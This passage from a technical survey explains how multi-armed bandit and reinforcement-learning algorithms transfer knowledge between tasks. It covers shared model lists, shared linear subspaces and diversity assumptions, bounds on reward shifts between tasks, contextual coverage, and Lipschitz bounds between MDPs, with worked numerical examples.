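Pan, Vermetten and López-Ibáñez (2025), in *Transfer Learning of Surrogate Models*, transfer a different kind of structure. They assume that stretching, shifting or rotating the inputs of an old function turns it into the new one. The learner keeps its model of the old function and uses a few new observations to estimate the transformation. On a standard set of test functions and a problem from the car industry, the transferred model was more accurate than both the unaltered old model and a new model fitted to the same few observations.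 The advantage was largest when new data were scarce.

Another approach trains a neural network on many simulated tasks to choose the next action directly from past observations. The choice of simulated functions then determines the structural assumptions. *IQS-BO* (2026) describes such a network with two alternative training sets. One mixes random functions from a GP with types that common GPs model badly, such as functions with flat plateaus or narrow bumps. The designer still chooses these types, so the network's assumptions come from the designer's judgement rather than from real earlier tasks.

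Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, start from a transformer that other researchers had trained to make predictions from tables of data. They leave the transformer largely unchanged and train a small network to choose actions. This method, POLAR, outperformed earlier networks trained to choose actions, with up to 100 times fewer training samples for each kind of task. It also did much better than using the same transformer's predictions to pick the action that looked best for the next step alone.

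A GP prior has one advantage over such predictions, which is that its kernel describes how the rewards of different actions vary together. Huang and colleagues note that even perfect predictions for each action separately don't determine this. If two untried actions each have a 50% chance of being good, a learner that plans ahead needs to know whether they are likely to be good together or whether one succeeds only when the other fails. POLAR therefore uses the transformer's internal representation of the data instead of its final predictions, although this representation isn't guaranteed to contain everything the learner needs.

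Rothfuss and colleagues' 2021 comparison included the neural process, an earlier type of network that predicts from past observations. It stopped improving early, like most of the learned priors, and F-PACOH found better solutions. That result predates the transformers that POLAR uses, so it doesn't show which approach is better now.

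## Must earlier tasks be diverse to reveal a shared structure?

Earlier tasks reveal only the parts of a shared structure that affected their rewards. The other parts are not identifiable, meaning that several structures would have produced the same rewards in every task so far. More data from the same kinds of task can't show which structure is right. This is why the estimator for the Lipschitz constant needed a minimum share of steep tasks, and why LIBO's guarantee didn't cover a kernel that mattered in only one task. The problem is easiest to analyse when the set of possible tasks is finite, or when rewards are linear and their parameters lie in a common subspace.

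### When the learner knows the possible tasks

*Sequential Transfer in Multi-armed Bandit with Finite Set of Models* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) assumes that every task is one of m models, each a complete list of mean rewards. A tutoring system, for example, may teach remedial, normal and honours students without knowing which type the next student is.

The algorithm mUCB (model-UCB) takes a list of models as input. In each round it keeps the models whose mean for every arm lies within the current confidence interval for that arm. It then picks the remaining model whose best arm has the highest mean, and plays that arm.

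Suppose the list contains tasks A and B from the first section, and the new task is B. The best arm in each task has a mean of 0.80, so the learner may start with arm 1, the best arm in task A. Model A gives this arm a mean of 0.80, but its true mean in the new task is 0.20. In a task of 10,000 rounds, about 40 plays are enough to rule out model A, and they add 24 to the regret. The learner then plays arm 4 for the rest of the task. It never plays arms 2, 3 or 5, because none of them is best in either model.

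A learner needs no more samples to reject a wrong model this way than to reject the arm the model recommends. The learner follows a wrong model only if that model's best mean is at least as high as the true best mean. So if the recommended arm is worse than the best arm by Δ, the model overstates its mean by at least Δ, and this error is at least as easy to detect as the gap between the arms. However, Azar and colleagues point out that mUCB never tries an arm that is best in no model, even though a few plays of such an arm might identify the task.

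### Estimating the models from past tasks

A learner rarely has a list of the possible models. A second algorithm, tUCB (transfer-UCB), estimates the models from past tasks and needs to be told only how many models there are. The learner doesn't know which tasks came from the same model, so it can't simply pool the samples from those tasks.

It uses a tensor method instead. In each task, the learner plays every arm at least three times, splits each arm's plays into three batches, and averages each batch. It then multiplies averages from different batches, such as arm 1's average in the first batch by arm 4's average in the second, and averages these products over all tasks. Because the noise in different batches is independent, it averages out over many tasks, leaving the average product of the two arms' true means.

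Products of two averages are not enough to identify the models. Take the earlier example in which half the tasks look like task A and half like task B. For arms 1 and 4, a different mixture has the same average means and the same pairwise products:

| | Share of tasks | Mean of arm 1 | Mean of arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model A | 50% | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| True model B | 50% | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| False model 1 | 60% | 0.745 | 0.346 |
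| False model 2 | 40% | 0.133 | 0.856 |

Products of three averages can distinguish the two mixtures. For arm 1 alone, the average product is 0.260 for the true models and 0.249 for the false ones. The products for every combination of three arms form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, which the method splits into the separate models.

The method requires the tasks to be independent draws from a fixed distribution in which every model has a positive probability. The models' lists of means must also be linearly independent, so that no list is a weighted sum of the others. Azar and colleagues prove that, once the number of tasks j is large enough, the error in the estimated means falls like 1/√j.

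A positive probability is a weak form of diversity that may take a long time to have any effect. A model that makes up 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 tasks. Even when it appears, its rarity makes estimation harder. If task B made up 1% of tasks instead of half, the error bound would be more than 10,000 times as large.

To allow for errors in the estimated models, tUCB adds a margin to their means before comparing them with samples from the new task. Its regret bound is never worse than that of an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB), and it approaches mUCB's as tasks accumulate. Azar and colleagues conclude that tUCB never suffers from negative transfer, where a learner does worse on a new task because of what it carried over. This holds only if the margin is at least as large as the real error, and the user has to guess a constant in the margin's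 formula because the learner can't compute it.

Total regret still grows in proportion to the number of tasks, because the learner has to work out which model it faces in each task. If it already knew, it could pool all samples from the same model, and its total regret would grow only logarithmically.

In a simulation with five models, seven arms and 5,000 tasks of 5,000 rounds each, tUCB's regret per task started at about the same level as UCB's and fell towards mUCB's, but didn't reach it. The models were hard to tell apart because two of them differed only in their best arms. For these models, the theorem requires more than 10^20 tasks, leaving out an unspecified constant, so tUCB began to help far earlier than the theorem guarantees.

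### Directions that no earlier task used

A list of models is impractical if every task is different. In a linear bandit, the learner chooses a vector a of d numbers, and the mean reward is a·θ, where θ is an unknown vector specific to the task. In a recommendation service, a could describe a film and θ a user's taste. The structural assumption is that every task's θ lies in the same m-dimensional subspace, with m much smaller than d. A learner that knows the subspace has to estimate only m numbers per task instead of d.

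Suppose d = 3, the shared subspace is the plane of all vectors (x, y, 0), and the learner can choose any action of length 1. If every earlier task had θ = (1, 0, 0), the learner knows only that the plane contains this vector. The plane's other direction could be (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or any combination of the two, and each possibility fits the past rewards equally well, however many tasks and rounds there were.

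Now suppose the learner guesses (0, 0, 1), and the next task has θ = (0, 1, 0). Every action in the guessed plane has a mean reward of 0, while the best action, (0, 1, 0), has a mean reward of 1. A learner that explores only in the guessed plane observes only noise and incurs an expected regret of 1 per round, so its total regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

The mistake can also be harder to notice. If θ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the learner finds that (1, 0, 0) is the best action in its plane, with a mean of 0.6. It loses 0.4 per round, and further plays only confirm the 0.6, just as further plays of arm 5 confirmed a wrong choice when the Lipschitz constant was too low. Small errors cause much less loss, because the loss grows with the square of the length of the part of θ outside the guessed plane. If that length is 0.1, the learner loses only 0.005 per round.

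Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, describe the same obstacle in linear regression, where a learner predicts outcomes instead of choosing actions. If the tasks leave out even one direction of the subspace, no method can recover that direction. They also show that with n samples of a new task, the squared error is of order d/n without transfer and δ² + m/n with it, where δ measures how far the estimated subspace tilts from the true one. For d = 50, m = 2 and n = 500, these are 0.1 and δ² + 0.004, so ignoring constants, transfer increases the error once δ exceeds about 0.31.

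### The usual diversity assumption

Noise can hide a direction that is rare or weak among the earlier tasks, so including every direction once isn't enough. Researchers usually measure diversity by averaging the matrix θθᵀ over the tasks. The average matrix's eigenvalues are the average squared lengths of θ along different directions. If 99 of 100 tasks have θ = (1, 0, 0) and one has θ = (0, 1, 0), the two nonzero eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. With an even split, both would be 0.5.

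The diversity assumption requires the smallest of the m eigenvalues to stay above a fixed level. When tasks arrive one after another, this must hold in every sufficiently large group of tasks. A learner can then estimate the whole subspace from a limited number of tasks and rely on it afterwards. Duong, Wang and Zhang (2025) object in *Beyond Task Diversity* that the assumption is hard to verify and may be false. In the three-dimensional example, a learner that has seen only (1, 0, 0) can't tell whether the shared subspace is a line or a plane whose second direction no task has used yet.

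The diversity assumption can also be easy to overlook. *Nearly Minimax Algorithms for Linear Bandits with Shared Representation* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) claims nearly optimal regret both for tasks played at the same time and for tasks played in sequence. Duong and colleagues found that a lemma in the proof relies on an unstated diversity assumption, and that the proof for sequences uses the inequality ‖θ − θ̃‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ − ‖θ̃‖, which is false in general. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the left side is about 1.41 and the right side is 0.

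The assumption that tasks are diverse is still common. *RepUCB* (2026), which studies tasks played at the same time, assumes that the shared structure is spread sufficiently across them.

### Exploring some tasks at random

Duong and colleagues remove the assumption with an algorithm called BOSS (Bandit Online Subspace Selection). It handles N tasks of τ rounds each. (In the discussion of Lipschitz constants, τ was a minimum number of plays, but here it is the length of a task.)

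BOSS starts with a long list of candidate subspaces, spaced finely enough that one of them is close to the true subspace. The candidates start with equal weights. In each task, the learner does one of two things.

- With probability p, it explores. It plays actions along all d coordinate directions, estimates θ, and plays the action that looks best for the remaining rounds. It then reduces the weight of every candidate subspace that is too far from the estimate of θ, roughly by half.
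- Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It explores only the m directions of that subspace before settling on an action.

While every task has θ = (1, 0, 0), all planes that contain this vector keep their weight. The learner may draw the wrong plane, but this does no harm because each of them contains the best action. When tasks along (0, 1, 0) begin, the learner may lose heavily at first. The next few exploration tasks then reduce the weight of planes that don't contain the new direction. The learner therefore needs to learn only the part of the subspace that current tasks use.

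The learner explores at random times, as in Brunskill and Li's schedule, so an adversary can't wait until exploration has ended to introduce a new direction.

With a suitable p, the total regret over all N tasks is of order

Nm√τ + N^(2/3)·τ^(2/3)·d·m^(1/3) + Nd² + τmd,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Solving each task separately gives Nd√τ. The table compares the two for d = 50, m = 2 and τ = 10^6, with constants and logarithms dropped.

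| Regret, in units of 10^8 | 10^4 tasks | 10^6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nm√τ (an oracle that knows the subspace) | 0.2 | 20 |
| N^(2/3)·τ^(2/3)·d·m^(1/3) (learning the subspace) | 2.9 | 63 |
| Nd² (a fixed amount per task) | 0.25 | 25 |
| τmd (a fixed amount for the series) | 1 | 1 |
| BOSS, total | 4.4 | 109 |
| Each task solved separately, Nd√τ | 5 | 500 |

With 10,000 tasks, the bound for BOSS is about 4.4 × 10^8, compared with 5 × 10^8 without transfer, so the learner gains very little. With a million tasks, it is about 1.1 × 10^10, compared with 5 × 10^10. Below about 7,500 tasks, the bound is worse than the one for solving each task separately.

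Under the formula for p, the learner explores a larger share of the tasks when the series is shorter, 54% with 10,000 tasks and 2.5% with a million. In the longer series, each exploration task uses about 315,000 of its million rounds to estimate θ. Even with unlimited tasks, the bound stays above the oracle's regret, because the first and third terms together add 4,500 per task. The oracle's regret is 2,000, and a learner without transfer has a regret of 50,000.

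If the tasks are diverse, an earlier algorithm by Qin and colleagues has a bound of order Nm√τ + dm√(τN). That is 0.3 × 10^8 for 10,000 tasks, about a fifteenth of the bound without diversity, and 21 × 10^8 for a million tasks, about a fifth. Duong and colleagues suspect that some of this difference is unavoidable without the diversity assumption, but nobody has proved it. The best known lower bound is of order Nm√τ + d√(mτN), slightly below the bound for diverse tasks, so a better algorithm might remove much of the difference.

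BOSS also needs an upper limit on m, and its guarantee covers only a fixed, ellipsoid-shaped set of actions. In most problems, its list of candidate subspaces is far too long to store.

Duong and colleagues tested BOSS on 4,000 tasks of 500 rounds, with d = 10 and m = 3. The tasks used one direction at first, a second from task 2,501 and a third from task 3,501. In theory, BOSS needs a list of about 11^30 subspaces, but the experiment used 100,000 random ones. BOSS still had lower regret than both separate learning and the algorithm that assumes diversity. Regret fell further when the researchers added the true subspace to the list, which a real learner couldn't do. They also tuned every algorithm's settings and ran each algorithm only five times.

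### Testing each task before relying on the subspace

A learner could check whether each new task fits what it already knows instead of exploring at random. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025) do this for prediction problems in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*. The learner first uses a small sample to fit the new task within its current subspace. If the error is low enough, it moves on. Otherwise, it collects a larger sample and re-estimates the subspace from all the tasks that failed the test.

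Even if an adversary chooses the order of the tasks, the test can fail only a limited number of times. That number grows at most in proportion to the task-eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest series of tasks in which each can still reveal something new. For an m-dimensional subspace and a permitted error of ε, the task-eluder dimension is at most of order m·log(1/ε). In simulations with 50 tasks and d = 10, the learner estimated the subspace 3 times when m was 3 and about 5 times when m was 5.

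Over N tasks, the method needs on the order of (mN + dm³)/ε² samples, ignoring logarithms. The second term is the extra samples needed to learn the subspace, and it doesn't grow with N. For d = 50 and m = 2, it equals the number of samples an oracle would need for 200 tasks.

The test requires the learner to know how noisy each task is, because otherwise it can't tell a missing direction from noise. It also requires data from all directions. In regression, a direction of θ outside the learner's subspace still affects the outcomes. A bandit learner that plays only actions within its subspace doesn't observe this effect, as the three-dimensional example showed. To run the test, it would have to try actions outside the subspace, which adds regret in every task.

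### How accurately can tasks determine a subspace?

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved in 2020 that diversity matters for every estimator. In the worst case, the error in the subspace is at least of order 1/√(νn), where ν is the smallest of the m eigenvalues and n is the total number of samples. But the best upper bounds were much higher when some directions were rare, so it was unclear how much rare directions increase the error.

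Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, settled this for linear regression and for a form of classification, under certain conditions on the size of the problem. With N tasks of n samples each, the lowest possible worst-case error is of order

√(d/(λnN)) + √(d/(λ²n²N)),

and never more than 1, where λ is again the smallest of the m eigenvalues.

Suppose d = 50 and there are 100 tasks with 5,000 samples each. If 99 tasks have θ = e₁ and one has θ = e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, then λ = 0.01. Earlier upper bounds on the error are about 1 in this case, so the estimated subspace could be completely wrong. The new bound is about 0.11, and it would be 0.014 if the tasks were divided evenly between e₁ and e₂.

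The figure of 0.11 is close to √(d/n) = 0.1, the order of error a learner would get by estimating e₂ from only the one task that uses it. The other 99 tasks hardly help to find it. So when part of a structure is rare, the number of tasks that use that part matters more than the total number.

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe reach this accuracy in regression by first rescaling the estimates of θ so that their average noise is equal in all directions. Without this step, uneven noise can tilt the estimated subspace, and the tilt may remain no matter how many tasks the learner adds. Their method also needs samples that cover all d directions well in every task. The exploration tasks in BOSS provide such samples, but a bandit algorithm that quickly concentrates on good actions doesn't.

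These results assume that all tasks share exactly the same subspace. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds for tasks whose subspaces are only similar, and allows for some outlier tasks.

Diverse tasks can also save samples when the learner can choose which task to work on. Russo and Proutiere, in *On the Sample Complexity of Representation Learning in Multi-Task Bandits* (2023), study tasks whose best actions all share one component, which the learner has to identify. One of their examples has two tasks and three candidates for this component. One wrong candidate does much worse than the right one in the first task but only slightly worse in the second, and the reverse is true of the other wrong candidate. The learner could eventually rule out both using either task alone, but it needs fewer samples if it uses each task to rule out the candidate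 that does much worse there.

### When similar tasks are more useful

"Diversity" can also mean something that makes transfer harder. *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) defines diversity as the share of variation between tasks that lies outside the shared subspace, so more diverse tasks have less structure in common.

Variation within the subspace isn't always useful either. If every earlier task had θ close to (1, 0, 0), the learner couldn't identify a shared plane, but it would have an excellent first guess for another task of the same kind. *Meta-LinEXP3* (2026) tests this form of transfer, where the learner carries over information about where θ usually lies, on series of 20 tasks with 30 rounds each. Transfer reduced regret more when the tasks' vectors pointed in more similar directions.

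## What if tasks share only a bound on how much they differ?

A learner may have no reason to think that similar arms give similar rewards, but good reason to think that each arm will be worth about as much as it was last time. It can then assume that no arm's mean reward moves by more than some amount V between tasks. If θ′(i) is the mean of arm i in an earlier task and θ(i) is its mean in the new one, the assumption is

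|θ(i) − θ′(i)| ≤ V.

Like the Lipschitz constant, V is a structural parameter, but it limits differences between tasks rather than between arms. The learner must keep its reward samples from earlier tasks, because V is useless without them. It doesn't need distances between arms, and samples of one arm provide no evidence about any other.

### From an old mean to a new limit

Suppose the learner measured arm 1 very precisely in an earlier task and found a mean of 0.4. If V is 0.1, the arm's mean is now at most 0.5. Once the learner finds that arm 2 has a mean of 0.6, it can exclude arm 1 without exploring it further.

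If the true shift was 0.3, arm 1 may now be the best arm, worth 0.7. A learner that excludes it would then lose 0.1 per round, or 10,000 over 100,000 rounds. As with an underestimated Lipschitz constant, further plays of arm 2 won't reveal the mistake.

Only an upward shift causes this problem. If arm 1 had fallen by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1, V would have been just as wrong, but excluding the arm would have been right.

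### How much is an old sample worth?

Prevost and colleagues (2025) calculated how far old samples can reduce exploration when rewards are Gaussian with a known variance σ². As in the Lipschitz case, a uniformly good algorithm needs total evidence of about log T to rule out that a poor arm i is as good as the best arm, whose mean is θ*. Each new sample of arm i provides evidence of (θ* − θ(i))²/(2σ²) on average.

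If arm i were now worth θ*, its old mean would have been at least θ* − V. An old sample therefore provides evidence of (θ* − V − θ′(i))²/(2σ²), provided that θ′(i) + V is below θ*, and otherwise none. With n′(i) old samples of equal variance, the algorithm has to play arm i at least about

(2σ²/(θ* − θ(i))²) · (log T − n′(i)·(θ* − V − θ′(i))²/(2σ²))

times for large T, or not at all in the limit if the second bracket is negative.

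The following table applies this formula to an arm whose mean is 0.4 in both the old and new tasks, when the best arm has a mean of 0.6. The variance is 1 and the task lasts 100,000 rounds. Without old samples, the learner would have to play the arm about 576 times.

| Allowed shift V | Value of an old sample, in new samples | Old samples that make new ones unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 576 |
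| 0.05 | 0.56 | 1,023 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 2,303 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 9,210 |
| 0.20 or more | 0 | no number is enough |

Their algorithm, KL-UCB-Transfer, applies the same calculation in each round t. For each arm, it finds the highest mean q for which the combined evidence against q, from old and new samples, is no more than log t plus a slower-growing term. It then plays the arm with the highest q. Suppose the arm in the table has 10 new samples and 1,000 old ones, with both sets averaging 0.4, and V is 0.1. At round 100,000, ignoring the slower-growing term, q is about 0.65. Without the old samples, q would be about 1.92, so the learner would be much more likely to play the arm. The regret of KL-UCB-Transfer matches the lower bound up to terms that grow more slowly than log T.

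Prevost and colleagues tested it on six arms with means from 1.0 down to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The learner had 1,000 old samples of each arm, and every old mean was too high by the same amount. The last column of this table follows from the lower bound and isn't a simulation result.

| Old means too high by | Allowed shift V | Poor arms whose old samples help (by mean) | Reduction in the regret bound over a million rounds |
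|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | none | 0% |
| 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.6, 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 34% |
| 0 | 0.05 | all five | 56% |

In the simulations, too, KL-UCB-Transfer beat the version without old samples only when the old means and V were accurate enough. The arms hardest to tell from the best one cause most of the regret, and V also has to be smallest for those arms.

Old samples of the best arm don't change the long-run bound, because the learner plays that arm nearly all the time with or without them. But they can increase regret early on, even if V is correct. In a 2026 test by Prevost and colleagues, two arms had means of 0.60 and 0.58. The learner had 1,000 old samples, all from the better arm, with a mean of 0.50, and V was 0.11. From the start, it treated the better arm as worth at most about 0.61 but allowed the other arm a much higher value. It explored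 the worse arm first, and its regret stayed above that of a learner without old samples for all 100,000 rounds.

### AST-UCB: pooling old and new samples

Rahul and Katewa (2024), in *Transfer in Sequential Multi-armed Bandits via Reward Samples*, had already proposed a simpler method called AST-UCB (All Sample Transfer UCB). It computes two upper limits on each arm's mean and uses the lower one. The first is the usual confidence limit from the current task. The second is the average of all the arm's samples, from the current task and earlier ones, plus an allowance for noise and V times the fraction of those samples that came from earlier tasks.

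The proven benefit grows with the number of tasks. If every gap is 0.2 and V is 0.05, the main term in the bound for the whole series is four times as large as for a single task without transfer, so transfer improves this term when there are more than four tasks. A smaller term still grows with the number of tasks, but not with their length. The guarantee requires V to be less than half the smallest gap because, in the worst case, an old mean was V higher than the new one and the learner has to allow for a further rise of V.

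In 2025, Prevost and colleagues compared KL-UCB-Transfer with AST-UCB on their six-arm problem, with old means 0.05 too high and V = 0.10. Over a million rounds and 100 runs, KL-UCB-Transfer had substantially lower regret. One reason is that AST-UCB pools old and new samples, which uses the evidence less efficiently. If all the methods have confidence limits of comparable width, a learner that keeps the samples separate can rule out the arm with a mean of 0.8 after about 628 new plays, compared with 691 for a learner without old samples. The pooled limit would take about 894, so AST-UCB would fall back on its usual limit and gain nothing from this arm's old samples.

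The test didn't suit AST-UCB particularly well. Rahul and Katewa designed the algorithm for rewards between 0 and 1 and a growing series of tasks, but the test used Gaussian rewards and one batch of old data.

AST-UCB also requires V to cover every pair of tasks in the series, and slow drift can break that condition. A mean that rises by 0.01 per task rises by 0.5 over 50 tasks. *Exploiting Adjacent Similarity in Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks via Transfer of Reward Samples* (Rahul and Katewa, 2024) therefore assumes a bound only on the change between consecutive tasks. Its algorithm, Tr-UCB, takes samples only from the preceding task, and takes fewer when V is large. With the paper's simulation settings, it takes at most about 200 samples per arm if V is 0.1 and 21 if V is 0.3. This cap keeps the possible bias within half the width of the confidence interval.

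### When an earlier algorithm chose the samples

The 2025 analysis by Prevost and colleagues assumes that the number of old samples was fixed in advance. In practice, old data often come from an earlier bandit algorithm, whose choices depended on the rewards it received. Their 2026 paper removes this assumption for rewards between 0 and 1.

KL-UCB-Transfer needs only a small change, replacing the squared differences with a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The guarantee has the same form as before, averaged over the possible numbers of old samples. The corresponding lower bound depends only on the average number of old samples, which can be misleading. If an earlier policy collects T samples of an arm with probability 10% and none otherwise, the average is large, but the learner usually has no old samples of that arm. The guarantee and the lower bound agree when the number of old samples varies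 little, except possibly when an arm's old mean plus V exactly equals the best new mean.

In one simulation, four arms had means of 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35. The old means were 0.02 to 0.03 lower, and V was 0.05. With 500 old samples of each arm, regret stayed close to zero for 100,000 rounds. When an ordinary bandit algorithm collected the same total of 2,000 samples, transfer still helped, but less, because the algorithm had seldom played the poor arms, whose samples would have saved the most exploration. The estimator for the Lipschitz constant had the same problem with data from efficient learners.

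The 2026 paper also analyzes what happens when V is too low. The best arm matters most in this case. U is that arm's old mean plus V, the highest value that V allows for it.

- If U is above the arm's true mean, the full guarantee holds.
- If U is below that mean but still above the mean of some poor arm, the learner plays this poor arm only a logarithmic number of times, though the guarantee is weaker.
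- If U is no higher than the poor arm's mean, there is no guarantee.

In the example at the start of this section, the old mean is 0.4, V is 0.1 and another arm has a mean of 0.6. This example is of the last type because U is 0.5. If the old data were 1,000 rewards of 0 or 1, KL-UCB-Transfer would try the excluded arm once at the start and then, according to its formula, not again for tens of millions of rounds.

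Prevost and colleagues simulated such a case with 500 old samples of each arm, and regret grew linearly. The old data did much less harm when an ordinary bandit algorithm had collected it. The arm that was now best had looked poor in the earlier task, so the algorithm had played it only a few times, and the misleading evidence against it was weak.

### What if nobody knows the limit?

Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that any algorithm that tries to discover V during the new task, so as to use the old data only when they are reliable, must give up some performance.

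The proof compares two possible new tasks that come with the same old data, collected when arm 1 was slightly better than arm 2. In the first task nothing has changed, while in the second, arm 2 has improved and is now better than arm 1. To benefit from the old data in the first task, the learner must play arm 2 only rarely, which leaves it too few samples to notice the improvement in the second. Unlimited old data wouldn't help, because they describe only the old means.

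Suppose the gap in the first task is T^(−1/4), or about 0.03 when T is a million rounds. If a learner's regret in that task is lower than an ordinary UCB algorithm's by some power of T, its regret in the second task is at least of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000, whereas UCB guarantees regret of order √T, or 1,000. For a similar reason, a learner couldn't learn the Hölder exponent within a task.

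Prevost and colleagues give a shorter argument about long-run regret. A learner that must be uniformly good whatever the shift must also be uniformly good when V = 1. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, V = 1 rules out no difference between tasks, so old samples can't reduce the lower bound on regret.

If someone supplies a valid V, Cheung and Lyu's algorithm MIN-UCB does at least as well as UCB up to constant factors. Like AST-UCB, it uses the lower of an ordinary limit and a pooled one. Its regret bound falls by

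n′(i)·(θ* − V − θ′(i))²/(θ* − θ(i))

for each poor arm with θ′(i) + V below θ*. For Gaussian rewards with equal variances, this equals the saving in the lower bound of Prevost and colleagues. The difference is in the term from which the saving is subtracted. For rewards with variance 1, MIN-UCB's bound allows about 128·log T/Δ² plays of an arm with gap Δ, compared with 2·log T/Δ² for KL-UCB-Transfer.

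Old data again look less useful when judged by worst-case regret. Cheung and Lyu found that, by this measure, they help only if V is smaller than about √(K/T), which is about 0.003 with 10 arms and a million rounds. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) studies the related problem of finding the best arm, ignoring the rewards earned along the way, and tests an algorithm called LUCB-H on old data with different biases.

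Over a long series of tasks, the learner can also estimate V from how much the means have changed so far. Rahul and Katewa do this in Tr-UCB2, a second version of their algorithm. In the first few tasks, the learner plays all arms equally often for a while. For each arm, it then estimates V as the largest change it has seen between consecutive tasks, with a margin for noise.

The simulation had 1,000 tasks, each with five arms and 10,000 rounds. Equal sampling took 2,000 rounds in each of the first 20 tasks, or 0.4% of all rounds. Tr-UCB2 had higher regret than Tr-UCB, which was given the true V, but lower regret than a learner without transfer. Reusing every sample from the preceding task as if nothing had changed worked well for small shifts but was worse than no transfer for large ones.

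The regret bound for Tr-UCB2 shows no benefit from transfer, as Rahul and Katewa acknowledge. The proof also doesn't account for the next change being larger than any before it, as a new task's steepest slope may be. If the changes are exchangeable, the nth is the largest so far with probability 1/n. Over 1,000 tasks, a new largest change would occur six or seven times per arm, although the margin for noise would cover the smaller increases.

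### Same rewards, different contexts

Tasks can also differ in the situations they present while the rewards in each situation stay the same. For example, two hospitals may treat different mixes of patients, even though a given treatment works equally well for similar patients in both. Cai and colleagues study this case for contextual bandits. They assume each arm's mean reward is a Hölder function of the context, with exponent α up to 1, and the learner starts with n′ samples from an earlier task.

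The value of those samples depends on two things. The first is how well the old contexts cover the new ones, which is measured by the transfer exponent. This is the smallest ρ such that, for any context x in the new task and any radius r up to 1, the probability that an old context fell within r of x is at least a constant times r^ρ times the probability that a new context does. It is 0 if old and new contexts have the same distribution. If new contexts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but the density of old ones is proportional to x, ρ is 1, because few old contexts lie near 0.

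The second is how thoroughly the earlier policy tried the arms. With K arms, the exploration coefficient κ is K times the lowest probability with which that policy chose any arm in any relevant context. If it never chose one of the arms, κ is 0. Cai and colleagues give the example of three arms and a policy that always chose the third. Even unlimited data from that policy would contain no information about the rewards of the other two arms.

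Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of contexts, that the probability of a context where the best two arms differ by less than δ is at most proportional to δ. With d-dimensional contexts and n new rounds, the best possible worst-case regret is then of order

n · (n + (κn′)^((d+2α)/(d+2α+ρ)))^(−2α/(d+2α)).

The second term in the inner sum is the number of new samples that would be as useful as the old ones. For example, a problem might have one-dimensional contexts, α = 1, a million new rounds and 100 million old samples. Ignoring constants, the regret is 100 without the old data.

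| Transfer exponent ρ | Exploration coefficient κ | New samples that the old data are worth | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 million | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 million | 63 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 98 |
| 3 | 1 | 10,000 | 99 |

Smoothness determines how widely the learner can use each sample. Cai and colleagues' algorithm divides the contexts into cells and, within each cell, combines old and new samples to eliminate poor arms. It divides a cell further only if several arms still look equally good there. Where there are many old samples, it explores less and can use smaller cells.

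Their lower bound has the same order as this regret, and it holds even if the learner sees the rewards of all the arms in every round. Uneven coverage of the contexts therefore limits transfer even without the usual bandit restriction of seeing only the played arm's reward.

This algorithm needs α, ρ and κ as inputs. A second version estimates α and comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret if the rewards are self-similar, the condition that made smoothness measurable within a task. It can estimate α from the old data because the reward functions are the same in both tasks, so the old samples provide information about both the arms and this structural parameter.

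### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a learner that takes action a in state s receives an expected reward R(s,a), between 0 and 1, and moves to state z with probability P(z|s,a). A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. The optimal value Q(s,a) is the highest expected total discounted reward the learner can obtain after taking a in s. It is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

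*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea of a bounded difference to a series of MDPs with the same states and actions. "Lipschitz" here means that optimal values change only gradually as the task changes, but similar actions within one task may still have very different values.

They start with the difference between the two tasks for a single state and action. Marking the old task with a prime and writing v′(z) for the highest optimal value of any action in state z in that task, they define

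D(s,a) = |R(s,a) − R′(s,a)| + γ·Σ_z v′(z)·|P(z|s,a) − P′(z|s,a)|.

A difference in one state also affects the value of every state from which the learner can reach it. The full distance d therefore adds up the differences along the way:

d(s,a) = D(s,a) + γ·Σ_z P(z|s,a)·max_b d(z,b).

Lecarpentier and colleagues prove that Q(s,a) and Q′(s,a) differ by at most d(s,a). The bound also holds with the two tasks swapped, so the learner can use the smaller of the two distances. If D is at most c everywhere, d is at most c/(1 − γ).

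Suppose γ is 0.9, the transitions are the same in both tasks, and expected rewards differ by at most 0.05. Optimal values then differ by at most 0.5. An action worth 4 in the old task is worth at most 4.5 in the new one, so the learner can ignore it in a state where it already has an action worth 5. The same argument excluded the arm with an old mean of 0.4.

Differences in transitions loosen the bound much more. If an action shifts 10% of its probability from one next state to another, and both are worth 5, D is 0.9 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If D is 0.9 everywhere, d is 9, and the upper limit of 4 + 9 = 13 exceeds the general maximum of 10. The old task then provides no help, even though the two next states are equally good.

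### The LRMax algorithm

LRMax (Lipschitz RMax) uses these limits to guide exploration. It builds on RMax, which assumes that every insufficiently tested action has the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ). RMax always chooses the action with the highest assumed value, so it tests an action until it has enough samples to estimate its rewards and transitions. LRMax replaces the maximum with the lowest limit from any earlier task, so it skips actions that cannot be good enough.

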